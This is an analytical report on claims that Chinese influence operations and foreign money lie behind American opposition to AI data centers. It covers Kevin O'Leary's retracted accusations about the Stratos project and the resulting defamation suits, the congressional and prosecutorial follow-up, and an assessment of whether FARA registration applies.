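Chinese accounts have attacked particular industrial projects in the United States before. In 2022 Spamouflage, which the cybersecurity firm Mandiant calls Dragonbridge, targeted the Australian company Lynas over its plan to build a rare earth processing plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates their processing. Accounts pretending to be Texans claimed that rare earth plants would cause radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects. The network then targeted two more companies, Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth, after announcements about new production in North America.

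Chinese operators have previously posed as local residents and stoked environmental fears to oppose an American factory. Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, both judged that the purpose was to damage competitors of China's rare earth industry. Graphika has also found Spamouflage making unfounded accusations against journalists who covered an investigation it wanted to discredit. It is therefore plausible that Chinese operators would try to stop an American data center.

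Masley reports that Mandiant found fairly limited engagement with the 2022 rare earth posts. Those posts had a much clearer aim than the ones in the data center case. Accounts posing as Texans opposed specific companies' plants, while the posts OpenAI describes complained about electricity prices across a region and did not single out a data center.

OpenAI compares the attack on Lynas with one on its own reputation, not with the posts about data centers. In late 2025, a set of fake X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI says was false. OpenAI also points out that China's 2021 five-year plan made rare earth materials a priority, and that the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan did the same for AI. The parallel is plausible, but five-year plans have so many priorities that nearly any important American technology company would match one.

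### What engagement figures miss

Researchers usually begin with likes, replies and reposts, because those are easy to count. They then try to discount those from other fake accounts. The Facebook report that OpenAI found, for instance, recommended that the operators' own accounts interact with one another to make the engagement look natural. After that, researchers look for signs that the material has spread further, such as a real person with a large following sharing it or a news outlet quoting it.

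A few posts can account for nearly all of a campaign's reach. According to DiResta, six networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran, produced 705,864 tweets. Of these, 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes, but the most successful got 31,303 engagements. A researcher therefore has to look for a rare successful post even when most posts failed. Nobody has found one among the data center accounts.

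X may also have caught only some of the accounts. If it caught one in ten, 2,000 accounts at three posts each would have written about 6,000 posts, less than 1 percent of the 2022 total. This calculation probably understates the accounts' influence, because the ones X caught likely include a disproportionate number of clumsy ones. An account suspended after three posts has no time to find an audience, while one that goes undetected for a year may have thousands of followers.

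Fewer people now look for covert networks than before. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024, and the State Department has since dismantled its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta helped run the Stanford work and has an interest in defending it, but the point is sound. Finding few covert accounts would be stronger evidence that few exist if more people had searched.

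Engagement also doesn't measure persuasion. Somebody may share a cartoon about electricity bills because they already agree with it, while somebody else may read it without reacting and remember it at the next council meeting. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't would hardly be possible, because almost nobody saw them.

Paid influencers are the largest gap in this research. If a Chinese company secretly paid a popular American to criticize data centers, the account and its followers would be real, and the login would come from the United States. Graphika's method would count that person as a domestic voice. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out such payments, though he saw no need for them when so many Americans were making the argument for free. Finding such a payment would take bank records, a contract or a witness. Social media researchers usually can't get these,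 but an investigator with a subpoena may be able to.

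## Kevin O'Leary's accusation and the industry's own campaign

Lyman's first report accused media outlets, nonprofits and foundations. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, also accused people by name. He told national audiences that they and two small organizations in Utah were working for the Chinese government against his data center. On June 25 he wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded any of them.

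### The Stratos project

O'Leary announced the Stratos Project in late April 2026. It was to cover 40,000 acres of Hansel Valley, an undeveloped part of Box Elder County in northern Utah, and would eventually need nine gigawatts, more than twice the continuous demand of the whole state. The fullest chronology is in a court complaint that Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) and three other plaintiffs later filed against O'Leary and Fox News. The plaintiffs are not neutral, but their complaint quotes the broadcasts at length.

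O'Leary sounded sympathetic at first, telling Fox viewers on April 27 that people dislike data centers "for good reason", because a data center on the grid can raise everyone's bills. His own would run on natural gas and stay off the grid. Residents were also worried about water, air quality and the Great Salt Lake, and the county received nearly 4,000 comments. The commissioners approved the project anyway on May 4.

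O'Leary said messages began flooding his social media that evening. He told followers he had received "tens of thousands" more than normal, according to Moneywise, and had his team find out who was behind them. On May 11 he said on Fox Business that they had found "two cells inside of Utah": Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that grades state legislators, and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm that helps Democratic candidates. He repeated the accusation in at least ten interviews and clips through June 3, five of them on Fox channels.

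These were odd targets, since each group had only posted about the project a few times. O'Leary named Taylor Knuth, who had left his job as the Alliance's director on April 2, before O'Leary announced Stratos. He also named the group's founder, Josh Kanter, who had never spoken publicly about the project. The Alliance was, however, petitioning for an ethics investigation of one of the project's backers, state senate president Stuart Adams, who chaired the board of the state authority that had approved Stratos. O'Leary had better grounds for mentioning the PSL, whose Salt Lake chapter joined rallies against the project.

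### IP addresses, tax returns and Arabella

O'Leary relied on IP addresses and tax filings, and neither could have proved what he said. An IP address identifies an internet connection and can suggest which country or city a user is in, unless the user has a VPN, but it doesn't reveal who is paying that user. Instagram and X also don't show account holders the IP addresses of people who message them, and O'Leary didn't explain on air how his team had obtained them. On May 25 he said that most of the Utah activity came from two addresses, the Alliance's and Elevate's. If so, two local groups had been posting from Utah about a project there, which anyone could have learned from their Instagram accounts.

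He also said he had given federal agents 90 pages of IP addresses from around the world. He may well have seen some foreign activity, because Axios found posts from South Asia and North Africa that highlighted the protests over Stratos. But those accounts would support his case against the two Utah groups only if he could connect them to the groups, and he published no evidence of a connection.

The tax filings were Form 990s, the annual returns of nonprofits. Elevate is a company and doesn't file them. Nonprofits file after their financial year ends, so no return that existed in May 2026 could show who was paying for opposition to a project O'Leary had announced in April. He told NBC that foreigners were sending money "by the hundreds of millions" to Utah organizations like the Alliance. But NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with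 the previous decade, as Michigan Public reported.

O'Leary's alleged link to China ran through Arabella Advisors, which he called a Chinese Communist Party organization on May 15. On June 3 he told CNN that Singham funded it. Arabella is American, as FOX 13 News, a Utah television station, pointed out at the time. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute report, Lyman connects Arabella with the New Venture Fund and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, and the main foreign donor he names there is Wyss, who is Swiss. Lyman discusses Singham in a separate part of the argument, and O'Leary seems to have merged the two. If the Alliance did receive a grant from one of those funds, that would tie it to a large pool of progressive donors, some of them European, but not to Beijing.

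O'Leary held up a chart on television that he said proved all this. According to the plaintiffs, neither the chart nor the "Investigative Report" it came from mentions China.

Lyman can't have been the source of the accusation, because O'Leary first made it a week before BPI published and had included Arabella in it by May 15. BPI's work later helped O'Leary. On May 20 Fox Business host Taylor Riggs told viewers that his claims matched the institute's findings, and O'Leary used BPI's graphic in a video that month. But Lyman's account of the three channels doesn't mention either Utah group. Viewers could easily have taken Lyman's report as confirmation of a claim he hadn't investigated.

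### The retraction and the lawsuits

The Alliance mostly answered with jokes. "The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada," it said in a press release, and it made a fundraising video with a hammer and sickle. Elevate wrote that Utahns and small donors funded it and that there was "no secret benefactor". O'Leary's business partner, Paul Palandjian, said on May 21 that the company was not calling any individual a foreign agent, but O'Leary returned to Fox three days later and repeated the accusation.

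The plaintiffs sent a legal demand on June 5. On June 10, a reporter asked O'Leary whether he still thought China was influencing opinion about the project, and he answered, "I don't know who's doing this." According to Status, his June 25 statement covered both organizations, as well as Kanter, Knuth and Gabrielle Finlayson, a founder of Elevate.

The next day Maria Bartiromo, who had hosted the first interview, read a correction and apologized on the network's behalf, according to a transcript in Media Matters' *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary* (2026). NBC removed its own interview. Todd Weiler, a Republican state senator who had repeated the claim, wrote, "Oops. I was duped," KSL NewsRadio reported.

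O'Leary confirmed to FOX 13 News that he had received a demand letter before he posted his correction, so the retraction may not have been entirely voluntary. But truth is a defense against defamation, and if he had tax records that proved his claim, he had every reason to publish them instead. He added that he still believed China was spreading misinformation about data centers across America, a much weaker claim that OpenAI's findings give some support.

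The Alliance, Elevate, Kanter and Finlayson sued O'Leary and Fox in federal court on July 15. O'Leary's attorney called the suit a "cash grab", and Fox said it had already corrected the record, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* (2026). Finlayson thought the correction was not enough after such an accusation. "You don't just move on after an apology," she said in News From The States' *Utahns sue O'Leary, Fox News over 'smear campaign'*.

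In September both defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Banta (2026) reports in *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as fact* that they consider the statements protected speech. American courts generally treat a statement as defamatory only if it asserts or implies a fact, so O'Leary's exact words matter. He once called the claim that the groups were proxies for the Chinese government "my argument", which helps his defense. But when an interviewer asked whether he was suggesting that the groups took Chinese money, he replied, "I'm not suggesting it. It's an irrefutable fact."

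If the judge decides that the plaintiffs are public figures, the plaintiffs will also have to prove that the defendants knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A Fox correspondent may have helped them do so by saying on air on May 27 that there had been "no independent verification" of the claims. O'Leary's earlier Fox interviews stayed online after that.

The request for dismissal was still pending when Knuth filed a second suit on October 14. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that he had been looking for work in May and says his job leads dried up. Fox said it would fight that suit too.

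### How far O'Leary cut the project

NPR reported that O'Leary had agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its original size, but Utah reporters put the cut at 20,000 acres (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says he'll shrink the Box Elder data center by 20,000 acres*), or "nearly half" (Tavss, 2026, *O'Leary agrees to reduce Stratos Project data center footprint by half*). Adams had demanded a 75 percent reduction on June 1, and NPR probably mistook that demand for the agreement.

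Both fractions refer to land. On October 1, KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported that the developers would limit the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity, but that the total could still eventually reach nine gigawatts. They may end up with as much power as they first planned, on half the land. Palandjian said the project was "not on hold", and engineering and environmental studies were continuing.

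The opposition changed the outcome through Utah's own Republican leaders. The speaker of the state house called for independent studies on May 15, and Gov. Spencer Cox ordered state agencies on May 29 to protect water and utility customers from large data centers. O'Leary himself gave an ordinary explanation for his trouble, admitting that he had "screwed up" the rollout and should have addressed environmental concerns from the start, according to East Idaho News' *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' initial rollout* (2026).

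O'Leary had also said on Fox that he was "100% good with" letting Utahns vote. Opponents have since sued to put the county's approval on the ballot, and his company is contesting the suit.

### Investors and trade groups

The fund manager Gavin Baker was more cautious than O'Leary. On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors, he said it was starting to seem as though there "might be a CCP-funded campaign", but he did not name any local group. The idea has an obvious appeal for people with money in AI, because a foreign campaign is easier to accept than the possibility that the public dislikes what they are building.

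Trade groups told Axios that they had cataloged waves of foreign posts but could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. The examples included "Indiana Life", another of the Bangladeshi Facebook pages, with 44,000 followers, and an account in Africa that described homes losing water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia. The New York Times had run a similar story about the water pressure.

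### Who pays for the other side

The industry has its own campaign. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, has paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

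In August 2026 Build American AI started a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions on advertising, research and "grassroots engagement", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It won't necessarily spend all $50 million on data centers, but that is more than the $39 million in foreign donations, for any purpose, that the American Energy Institute counted for 12 organizations opposing them. It is also about 250 times the yearly revenue of Alliance for a Better Utah. O'Leary wanted people to ask protesters, "Who paid for you to be here?", and Kansas residents could reasonably ask the same of anyone the campaign recruits.

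In its messaging, Build American AI takes the opponents' complaints seriously. It praises Gov. Abbott of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they need, and says that new data centers "must benefit communities first". This makes sense as a reply to voters who are worried about their bills, but little sense as a response to a campaign run from Beijing.

Lyman writes that local deliberation works "only when the public can see who is bankrolling" the campaigns around it. Neither side fully meets that standard:

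| Group | Role | Can the public see who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyss and Oak foundations | Fund some opponents | Largely; both disclose their grants |
| Sixteen Thirty Fund | No known payment to opponents of data centers | Only in part |
| PSL | Opponent | No |
| Alliance for a Better Utah | Critic of Stratos | Yes, according to the group |
| Leading the Future | Supports the AI industry | Yes, in federal election filings |
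| Build American AI | Supporter of data centers | It need not name its donors |
| BPI | Supporter of data centers | Only a few donors are known |

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), like the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which Lyman criticizes for a "secret paid-influencer program" that a House committee is investigating. Even if an influencer labels a post as an advertisement for Build American AI, viewers can't tell which companies or investors paid for it. The group is also starting a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who share its aims. The super PAC will have to report its donors, but if Build American AI is the donor, the original source of the money will stay hidden.

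American law treats foreign money differently, as Lyman could point out, and American investors are entitled to lobby for their own industry. This is a fair reason to regulate foreign donors more strictly, but not to let domestic ones stay anonymous. In its press release, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) asks Congress to require disclosure only of foreign funding, but it also asks state and local officials to ensure "full transparency" about who funds groups that weigh in on data center decisions. Officials who adopted the second proposal would have to ask Build American AI and BPI to disclose their donors.

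## How Congress and federal prosecutors took up the allegation

Congress was investigating Singham's nonprofits well before anyone there connected them with data centers. In September 2025 Rep. Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, called The People's Forum "a likely CCP-funded propaganda arm", according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute. (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.) The Senate Judiciary Committee, under Sen. Chuck Grassley, demanded to know whether the network's American groups had to register under FARA. After meeting the US attorney for Washington, DC, Rep. Anna Paulina Luna predicted that the Justice Department would charge Singham with breaking that law.

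Smith wrote to Tricontinental on February 9, 2026, and held a hearing on foreign influence in nonprofits the next day. On April 8 he and Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked Treasury Secretary Bessent and the IRS to examine charities with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026) places those charities in the "United Front", the party's effort to win over people outside it.

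Lyman describes the April letter as a request to examine Singham's groups. But according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's summary in *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, Smith and Moolenaar relied on a New York Times investigation of at least 53 charities that had endorsed political candidates or raised money for them, and mentioned Singham's groups as the subject of an earlier inquiry.

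ICNL's summaries of the April and May letters do not mention data centers, but Lyman lists "four separate House committee inquiries" among the primary sources for his report. An inquiry shows that a committee chairman is suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the suspicion is right, and it became weaker once the chairmen began citing Lyman.

### The House letter of June 4

Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S* (2026) reports that in March Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, thought China and Russia might be feeding misinformation to the American press, but wasn't sure.

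By June 4 he was much more certain. He and two subcommittee chairmen, John Joyce and Bob Latta, wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and the heads of the president's science advisory council about evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They asked for a briefing by June 18. Their evidence came from BPI and Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists.

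In a press statement quoted in WNKY's *Guthrie requests investigation of ‘campaigns working to slow American AI progress’*, Guthrie says that foreign adversaries "may be attempting to influence" decisions about data centers. He then treats this possibility as fact, saying that Americans deserve to know who is paying for "the disinformation campaign".

Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a campaign against data centers. Both describe funding, similar messages and shared ideology. Food & Water Watch, which had organized the coalition letter, called the chairmen's claims "disingenuous attacks".

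The same day, a reporter asked President Trump whether he worried that China was funding the movement. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said, adding that "they do things to us, and we do things to them." Trump had just mentioned a "great meeting with China", so he may have been avoiding a quarrel, but his answer still gave the FBI little reason to hurry.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had taken the opposite view in May, saying the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". He also said people who used to fight over climate change had moved on to data centers. That claim is closer to Lyman's argument about European foundations than to an accusation against Beijing.

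### What Sen. Cotton changed

Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on June 10. The letter, Cotton (2026), is short and cites two sources, Lyman's report and the 2023 Times investigation of Singham. Cotton concedes, as Lyman does, that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs. But he strengthens several of the claims he takes from Lyman:

| Subject | Lyman, May 18 | Cotton, June 10 |
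|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Whether the three streams "formally coordinate is a question for FARA enforcement" and other authorities | "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" |
| Who pays Singham's network | Delhi police "explicitly charged" that the Chinese government does | "various investigations have found" that it does |
| Singham's ties to the party | Congress is looking into his "reported ties" | The government is scrutinizing "his ties" |
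| The $2 billion | "Multiple foreign-tied charitable vehicles" gave it | Charities "tied to this campaign" gave it |

The first and last changes matter most together. Lyman treats the European foundations as separate from China, except for what he insinuates about Oak. Cotton says the Communist Party runs the whole network, then describes the foundations' $2 billion as tied to the network's campaign. A Justice Department lawyer who read only the letter would probably conclude that a Swiss medical device fortune was being used on Beijing's behalf.

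Cotton's "investigations" consist of one police accusation in the NewsClick case, since the Times did not find that the Chinese government funded Singham's network. Lyman is partly to blame, because he had already presented that accusation as a judicial finding in his conclusion. Cotton does qualify his claim by writing that the charities "reportedly" gave the money.

Fox News, which obtained the letter first, called the campaign "covert", although Lyman had written that none of it was hidden. Cotton told the network that China wanted to "kneecap our processing power". He has also introduced a bill that would let data centers build their own power systems off the public grid, so he evidently believes the complaint about electricity bills needs an answer regardless of who spreads it.

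Smith went further than Cotton in an interview for NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, saying "We've tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that were organizing the protests. His committee has published nothing that supports this. The money described in its letters is Singham's, much of it from an account at a Goldman Sachs charity. NOTUS also mistakenly reported that BPI had identified "Chinese billionaires" among the donors. Singham lives in Shanghai but is American.

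Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute who wants the data centers built, thought the approach was a mistake. He wrote that pretending China had manufactured the public's anxiety about AI was "the surest path to failure". This practical objection would hold even if Smith were partly right, because voters who worry about their bills would still worry after the IRS had acted against The People's Forum.

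### From letters to subpoenas

Republicans in Congress kept writing through the summer and fall:

| Date (2026) | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Guthrie, Joyce and Latta | FBI and White House science advisers | A briefing |
| June 10 | Cotton | Justice Department | A full investigation |
| July 21 | Lance Gooden and five other House members | Justice Department | A review of disclosure and FARA registration |
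| July 21 | Smith | The People's Forum, BreakThrough News, Tricontinental | Documents, under subpoena |
| September 10 | House Science Committee | Indivisible, Sierra Club, 350.org, Oil Change International | Records about foreign funders and FARA |
| September 23 | Smith and Moolenaar | IRS | An investigation of tax-exempt groups |
| By December 3 | Pat Fallon | Justice Department | An investigation of the Maryland campaign |

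Only Smith's subpoenas legally compelled anyone to hand over anything.

The letter from Gooden (2026), a Texas Republican, is the most careful. He writes that recent reporting "raises questions" about how far groups with foreign links "may be shaping these debates". He also cites OpenAI's findings, which are better evidence of Chinese activity than anything in Lyman's first report. He asks whether groups that campaign on AI are properly disclosing money from adversarial governments, and whether any of them should register under FARA. Both are reasonable questions for a legislator to ask. But he repeats BPI's description of the PSL as "the political arm of the Singham network", which suggests a degree of control that BPI did not demonstrate.

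Smith issued the subpoenas on the same day as Gooden's letter. They demanded records of foreign contributions, of communications with Singham about money and governance, and of fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity extends its tax-exempt status to a project that lacks its own. In the cover letters, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cited more than $22 million that Singham's donor-advised fund had given The People's Forum between 2017 and 2022. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and public filings need not link a particular grant to the donor.

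The nonprofits had resisted for months. A lawyer for The People's Forum questioned whether the inquiry had a legislative purpose. The objection is serious because Congress may demand documents to help it write laws, but not simply to expose people or to do a prosecutor's job. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) answered on May 4 that its purpose "is clear", since it writes the rules for tax-exempt groups. Smith later made that easier to doubt when he said, in the announcement of the subpoenas, that he was investigating how the party used charities to "sow chaos and division" (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026).

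Stern (2026), who directs advocacy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, called the demand on BreakThrough News an attack on journalism. NYIC's *71 Organizations in Solidarity With The People’s Forum Against House Investigation* compared Smith's language to that of the McCarthy era. In October, Smith named three BreakThrough journalists and threatened to subpoena them for questioning, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026), which the foundation runs.

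One demand on BreakThrough is for financial records, which tax-exempt groups already give the IRS and which could show a legislator whether the disclosure rules work. The other is for testimony from its reporters, who may know little about who funds it. Questioning them under oath would probably do more to frighten them than to inform Congress.

In its letters of September 10, the Science Committee took up the European part of Lyman's argument and asked four groups for any analysis they had done of their duties under FARA. Five days later, Lyman testified about the alleged campaign before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced.

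On September 23 Smith and Moolenaar asked the IRS whether charities had broken the tax rules by "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction", as ICNL quoted them. They cited BPI and OpenAI. Nomani and Mizell (2026) covered the request for Fox in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, a headline that implies the dispute already existed.

According to ICNL, Smith and Moolenaar's request relied on the PSL's campaigns against data centers. But Gooden's letter describes the PSL as an unincorporated political party, so it has no charitable status to lose. The charities funded by Singham have that status, but they have published much less about data centers. A charity may also lobby for a moratorium, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does.

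Fallon, who had signed Gooden's letter in July, then took up the Prince George's County case. *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported Fallon's request to the Justice Department on December 3, about three weeks after conservative outlets recast McCollum's petition as a story about China.

### The Manhattan grand jury

On June 29, 2026, the day BPI published its second report, Fox News reported that a federal grand jury in Manhattan was investigating Singham. A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear prosecutors' evidence in secret and decide whether to bring charges. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, attributed the news to unnamed sources, who also said that the grand jury had issued subpoenas, that US Attorney Jay Clayton had opened the investigation with Blanche's authorization,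 and that Jodie Evans was also a target.

Crozier (2026) confirmed the investigation later that day in the Washington Examiner article *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, citing "a source familiar with the matter". The two outlets may have spoken to the same person, but the investigation very likely exists, since Smith welcomed it publicly and nobody involved seems to have denied it.

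Nomani's sources described a grand jury investigation into alleged financial crimes, part of a wider effort against fraud and money laundering in the nonprofit sector. They did not mention data centers in the published account. Gooden's letter cites the story among reports about Singham's influence on the American debate over AI, but the grand jury is not known to be considering that subject.

The investigation could still matter a great deal to Lyman's case because prosecutors can obtain bank records and emails that the Times reporters never saw. Those might show whether Singham was giving away his own money or someone else's. But a charge such as tax fraud would not settle that by itself, because it could also involve money he earned by selling his software company.

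No charge against Singham or Evans had become public by early December. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), an announcement about an unrelated case, names Jamie McDonald as US attorney, so Clayton no longer runs the Manhattan office. A change of prosecutor doesn't end a grand jury investigation. Lyman complained in May that none of Singham's groups had registered under FARA or lost its tax exemption, and there is no public sign that any has since.

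The congressional inquiries are at more immediate risk. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, when Smith, Guthrie and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. House subpoenas lapse at the end of a Congress, so The People's Forum and the others may only have to resist them for another month. Cotton, Gooden and Fallon can keep writing letters, but members of the minority can't compel anyone to answer.

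The Justice Department and the IRS will remain under Trump. Democrats will probably take more interest in how those agencies treat left-leaning nonprofits than in the nonprofits themselves. In September, a group of senators had already written to Bessent to complain about reports that Treasury officials wanted to act against such groups before the midterms (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

### Has the FARA threshold been met?

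Lyman writes that "the legal threshold for designation has been met in public reporting", and that the failure to act is a policy choice "rather than an evidentiary gap." FARA has no designations, so the wording is slightly off. Agents are supposed to register on their own initiative. If they don't, the Justice Department can write to them, sue to make them register or, if the failure was willful, prosecute. Lyman also addresses the recommendation to the FBI and to Treasury, where he used to work, but Treasury doesn't administer FARA.

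For a group to be an unregistered agent, four things have to be true:

1. There is a foreign principal.
2. The group acts at that principal's order or request, or under its direction or control.
3. It does political work, or certain related work such as publicity or fundraising, in the United States for the principal or in its interests.
4. No exemption applies.

The Chinese government and the Communist Party are plainly foreign principals. Singham probably is one too, even though he is an American. Under FARA, a person outside the United States is a foreign principal unless he is both a US citizen and domiciled in the United States, meaning that his permanent home is there. If Singham's permanent home is in Shanghai, his citizenship doesn't exempt him.

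Lyman doesn't make this point, but it is better than the argument he does make. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that Beijing is behind Singham. They could probably treat Singham himself as the foreign principal under FARA, even though he is American, and his nonprofits as the agents. Wyss, the other billionaire in the report, probably isn't a foreign principal under the same rule. He is a Swiss citizen, but he lives in Wyoming, so he is not a person outside the United States, and his foundation is an American charity.

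Agency is hard to establish because neither money nor agreement is enough on its own. A soybean farmer who tells a senator he opposes tariffs on China wants much the same thing as the Chinese government, but he isn't its agent, because it didn't ask him to speak. If agreement were enough, much of the country would have to register as foreign agents whenever a foreign government took a position on American policy.

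FARA can apply without an employment contract, because a "request" from a foreign principal can be enough. In a 1982 case about an Irish republican fundraising group, the federal appeals court that covers New York said a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. The Justice Department's guidance therefore considers how specific the request was, whom the principal asked and whether the principal paid for the work. A speech by Xi Jinping calling on friends of China to resist American technology policy would be too general to count. An email from a Shanghai official asking Tricontinental to publish an essay on chip controls would probably qualify.

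If Singham is treated as the principal, the public evidence supports part of a FARA case. He could fire the board of the largest nonprofit that passed on his money, so he had real control over it. FARA also covers people who act at the request of an intermediary that a foreign principal mostly finances, so routing the money through a mailbox in Illinois would not exempt anyone. But the public evidence doesn't show a request to do something political in the United States. The clearest sign of editorial direction is an editor's resignation over an outside directive, but that was at New Frame in South Africa, where FARA doesn't apply.

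If Beijing is the foreign principal, the best evidence is cooperation on particular projects, such as the YouTube show that Shanghai's propaganda department helped finance. An American group that worked on a similar project at the department's request might have to register as a foreign agent for that work. This would still fall far short of showing that the department asked for a campaign against data centers.

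The House Oversight Committee blurred this requirement in a September letter to Bloomberg Philanthropies about its climate grants. ICNL quotes the committee's worry that activists might be "knowingly or unknowingly acting as agents of the CCP". People can be mistaken about who is ultimately behind a request, but someone who never received a request is not an agent just because the result benefits China.

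The political activity requirement is easier to meet. FARA covers attempts to influence the American public about the domestic or foreign policies of the United States, which would include CodePink's article on data centers and Tricontinental's essays on chips. It is less clear that FARA covers a campaign for a county zoning change, since a county's policy may not count as a policy of the United States.

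Few of FARA's exemptions seem likely to help the network. The law exempts scholarly work, but the Justice Department doesn't apply that exemption to political activity. FARA also exempts American news organizations, but only if no foreign principal finances them. That condition could disqualify BreakThrough News if Singham counts as a foreign principal.

Public reporting provides enough evidence to justify an investigation, mainly because of Singham's control over the money, but it doesn't establish that any of his groups had to register. This leaves an evidentiary gap, contrary to Lyman's claim. Even a successful case might concern something other than data centers, such as the network's coverage of Xinjiang.

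The four groups that heard from the Science Committee are further from the threshold. Oak is based in Switzerland and would count as a foreign principal. The Sierra Club or 350.org would become its agent only by doing political work that Oak directed or requested, and a grant for general expenses or an unrelated climate project wouldn't show that.

Current policy also makes a criminal FARA case less likely. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, and to focus on civil enforcement. This may be one reason the Manhattan investigation reportedly concerns financial crimes. Bondi has since left office, and Blanche could read the policy more loosely.

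Blanche is under pressure to do so. In September 2025 Trump ordered investigations of Americans living abroad who break FARA or launder money when funding groups that encourage domestic terrorism. Singham fits that description in living abroad, but an essay about semiconductors fits it less well.

### Disclosure of foreign gifts

Lyman's first recommendation is a law requiring public disclosure of the foreign money behind policy advocacy by 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) groups. The case for it doesn't depend on his being right about China. He and his critics have spent months arguing over how much foreign money reached data center opponents, and better filings would have settled some of that quickly.

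Smith's committee approved several related bills in July. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability* (2026) describes three that bear on Lyman's proposal:

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Funding Transparency Act (H.R. 9772) | Make tax-exempt groups report their total gifts from foreign nationals, with a separate line for countries such as China | 23–18 |
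| Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act (H.R. 9771) | Tax large groups that take foreign gifts and then give to political committees or 501(c)(4)s | 23–16 |
| Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act (H.R. 9721) | Make charities disclose certain projects they sponsor, and tax groups that merely pass money on for someone who isn't tax-exempt | 23–15 |

The Foreign Funding Transparency Act probably would not cover Singham, because he is an American citizen, not a foreign national. Rep. Lance Gooden's earlier bill, as his office describes it, covers gifts from foreign governments and political parties, so it would exclude Singham, Wyss and Oak. If Congress wants to know about Singham's money, it could borrow FARA's definition and cover anyone whose permanent home is abroad.

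The fiscal sponsorship bill most closely matches how Singham's money moved, because the mailbox nonprofits existed largely to pass it on. It might also identify projects such as the Climate and Clean Energy Equity Fund, which Lyman suspects of supporting local protesters. The elections bill concerns a different problem. To justify it, the committee cites the nearly $31 million that the Sixteen Thirty Fund sent to political committees in the 2024 cycle, and mistakenly describes the fund as belonging to Wyss.

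Privacy is the main objection to disclosure laws. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to identify its members, who might have lost their jobs or been attacked. In 2021 it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. A Chinese dissident abroad who supports an American human rights group has an obvious reason to stay anonymous.

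The Foreign Funding Transparency Act largely avoids this problem by requiring totals rather than names. But readers would not learn whether a group's $2 million from abroad, say, came from one billionaire or a thousand exiles. A sensible compromise would be to require names only for very large gifts, with an exception for donors who can show they are in danger.

All three bills will expire in January. Democrats have long proposed broader disclosure of political money, so the idea could survive, but they would probably want it to cover American donors as well.

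### Enforcement

Lyman's second recommendation is for the government to act on the failure of Singham's groups to register under FARA. The case for this is that the network hid its main donor for years and prosecutors can find things that reporters can't. If the law applies to Singham, the government shouldn't ignore him just because his causes are political.

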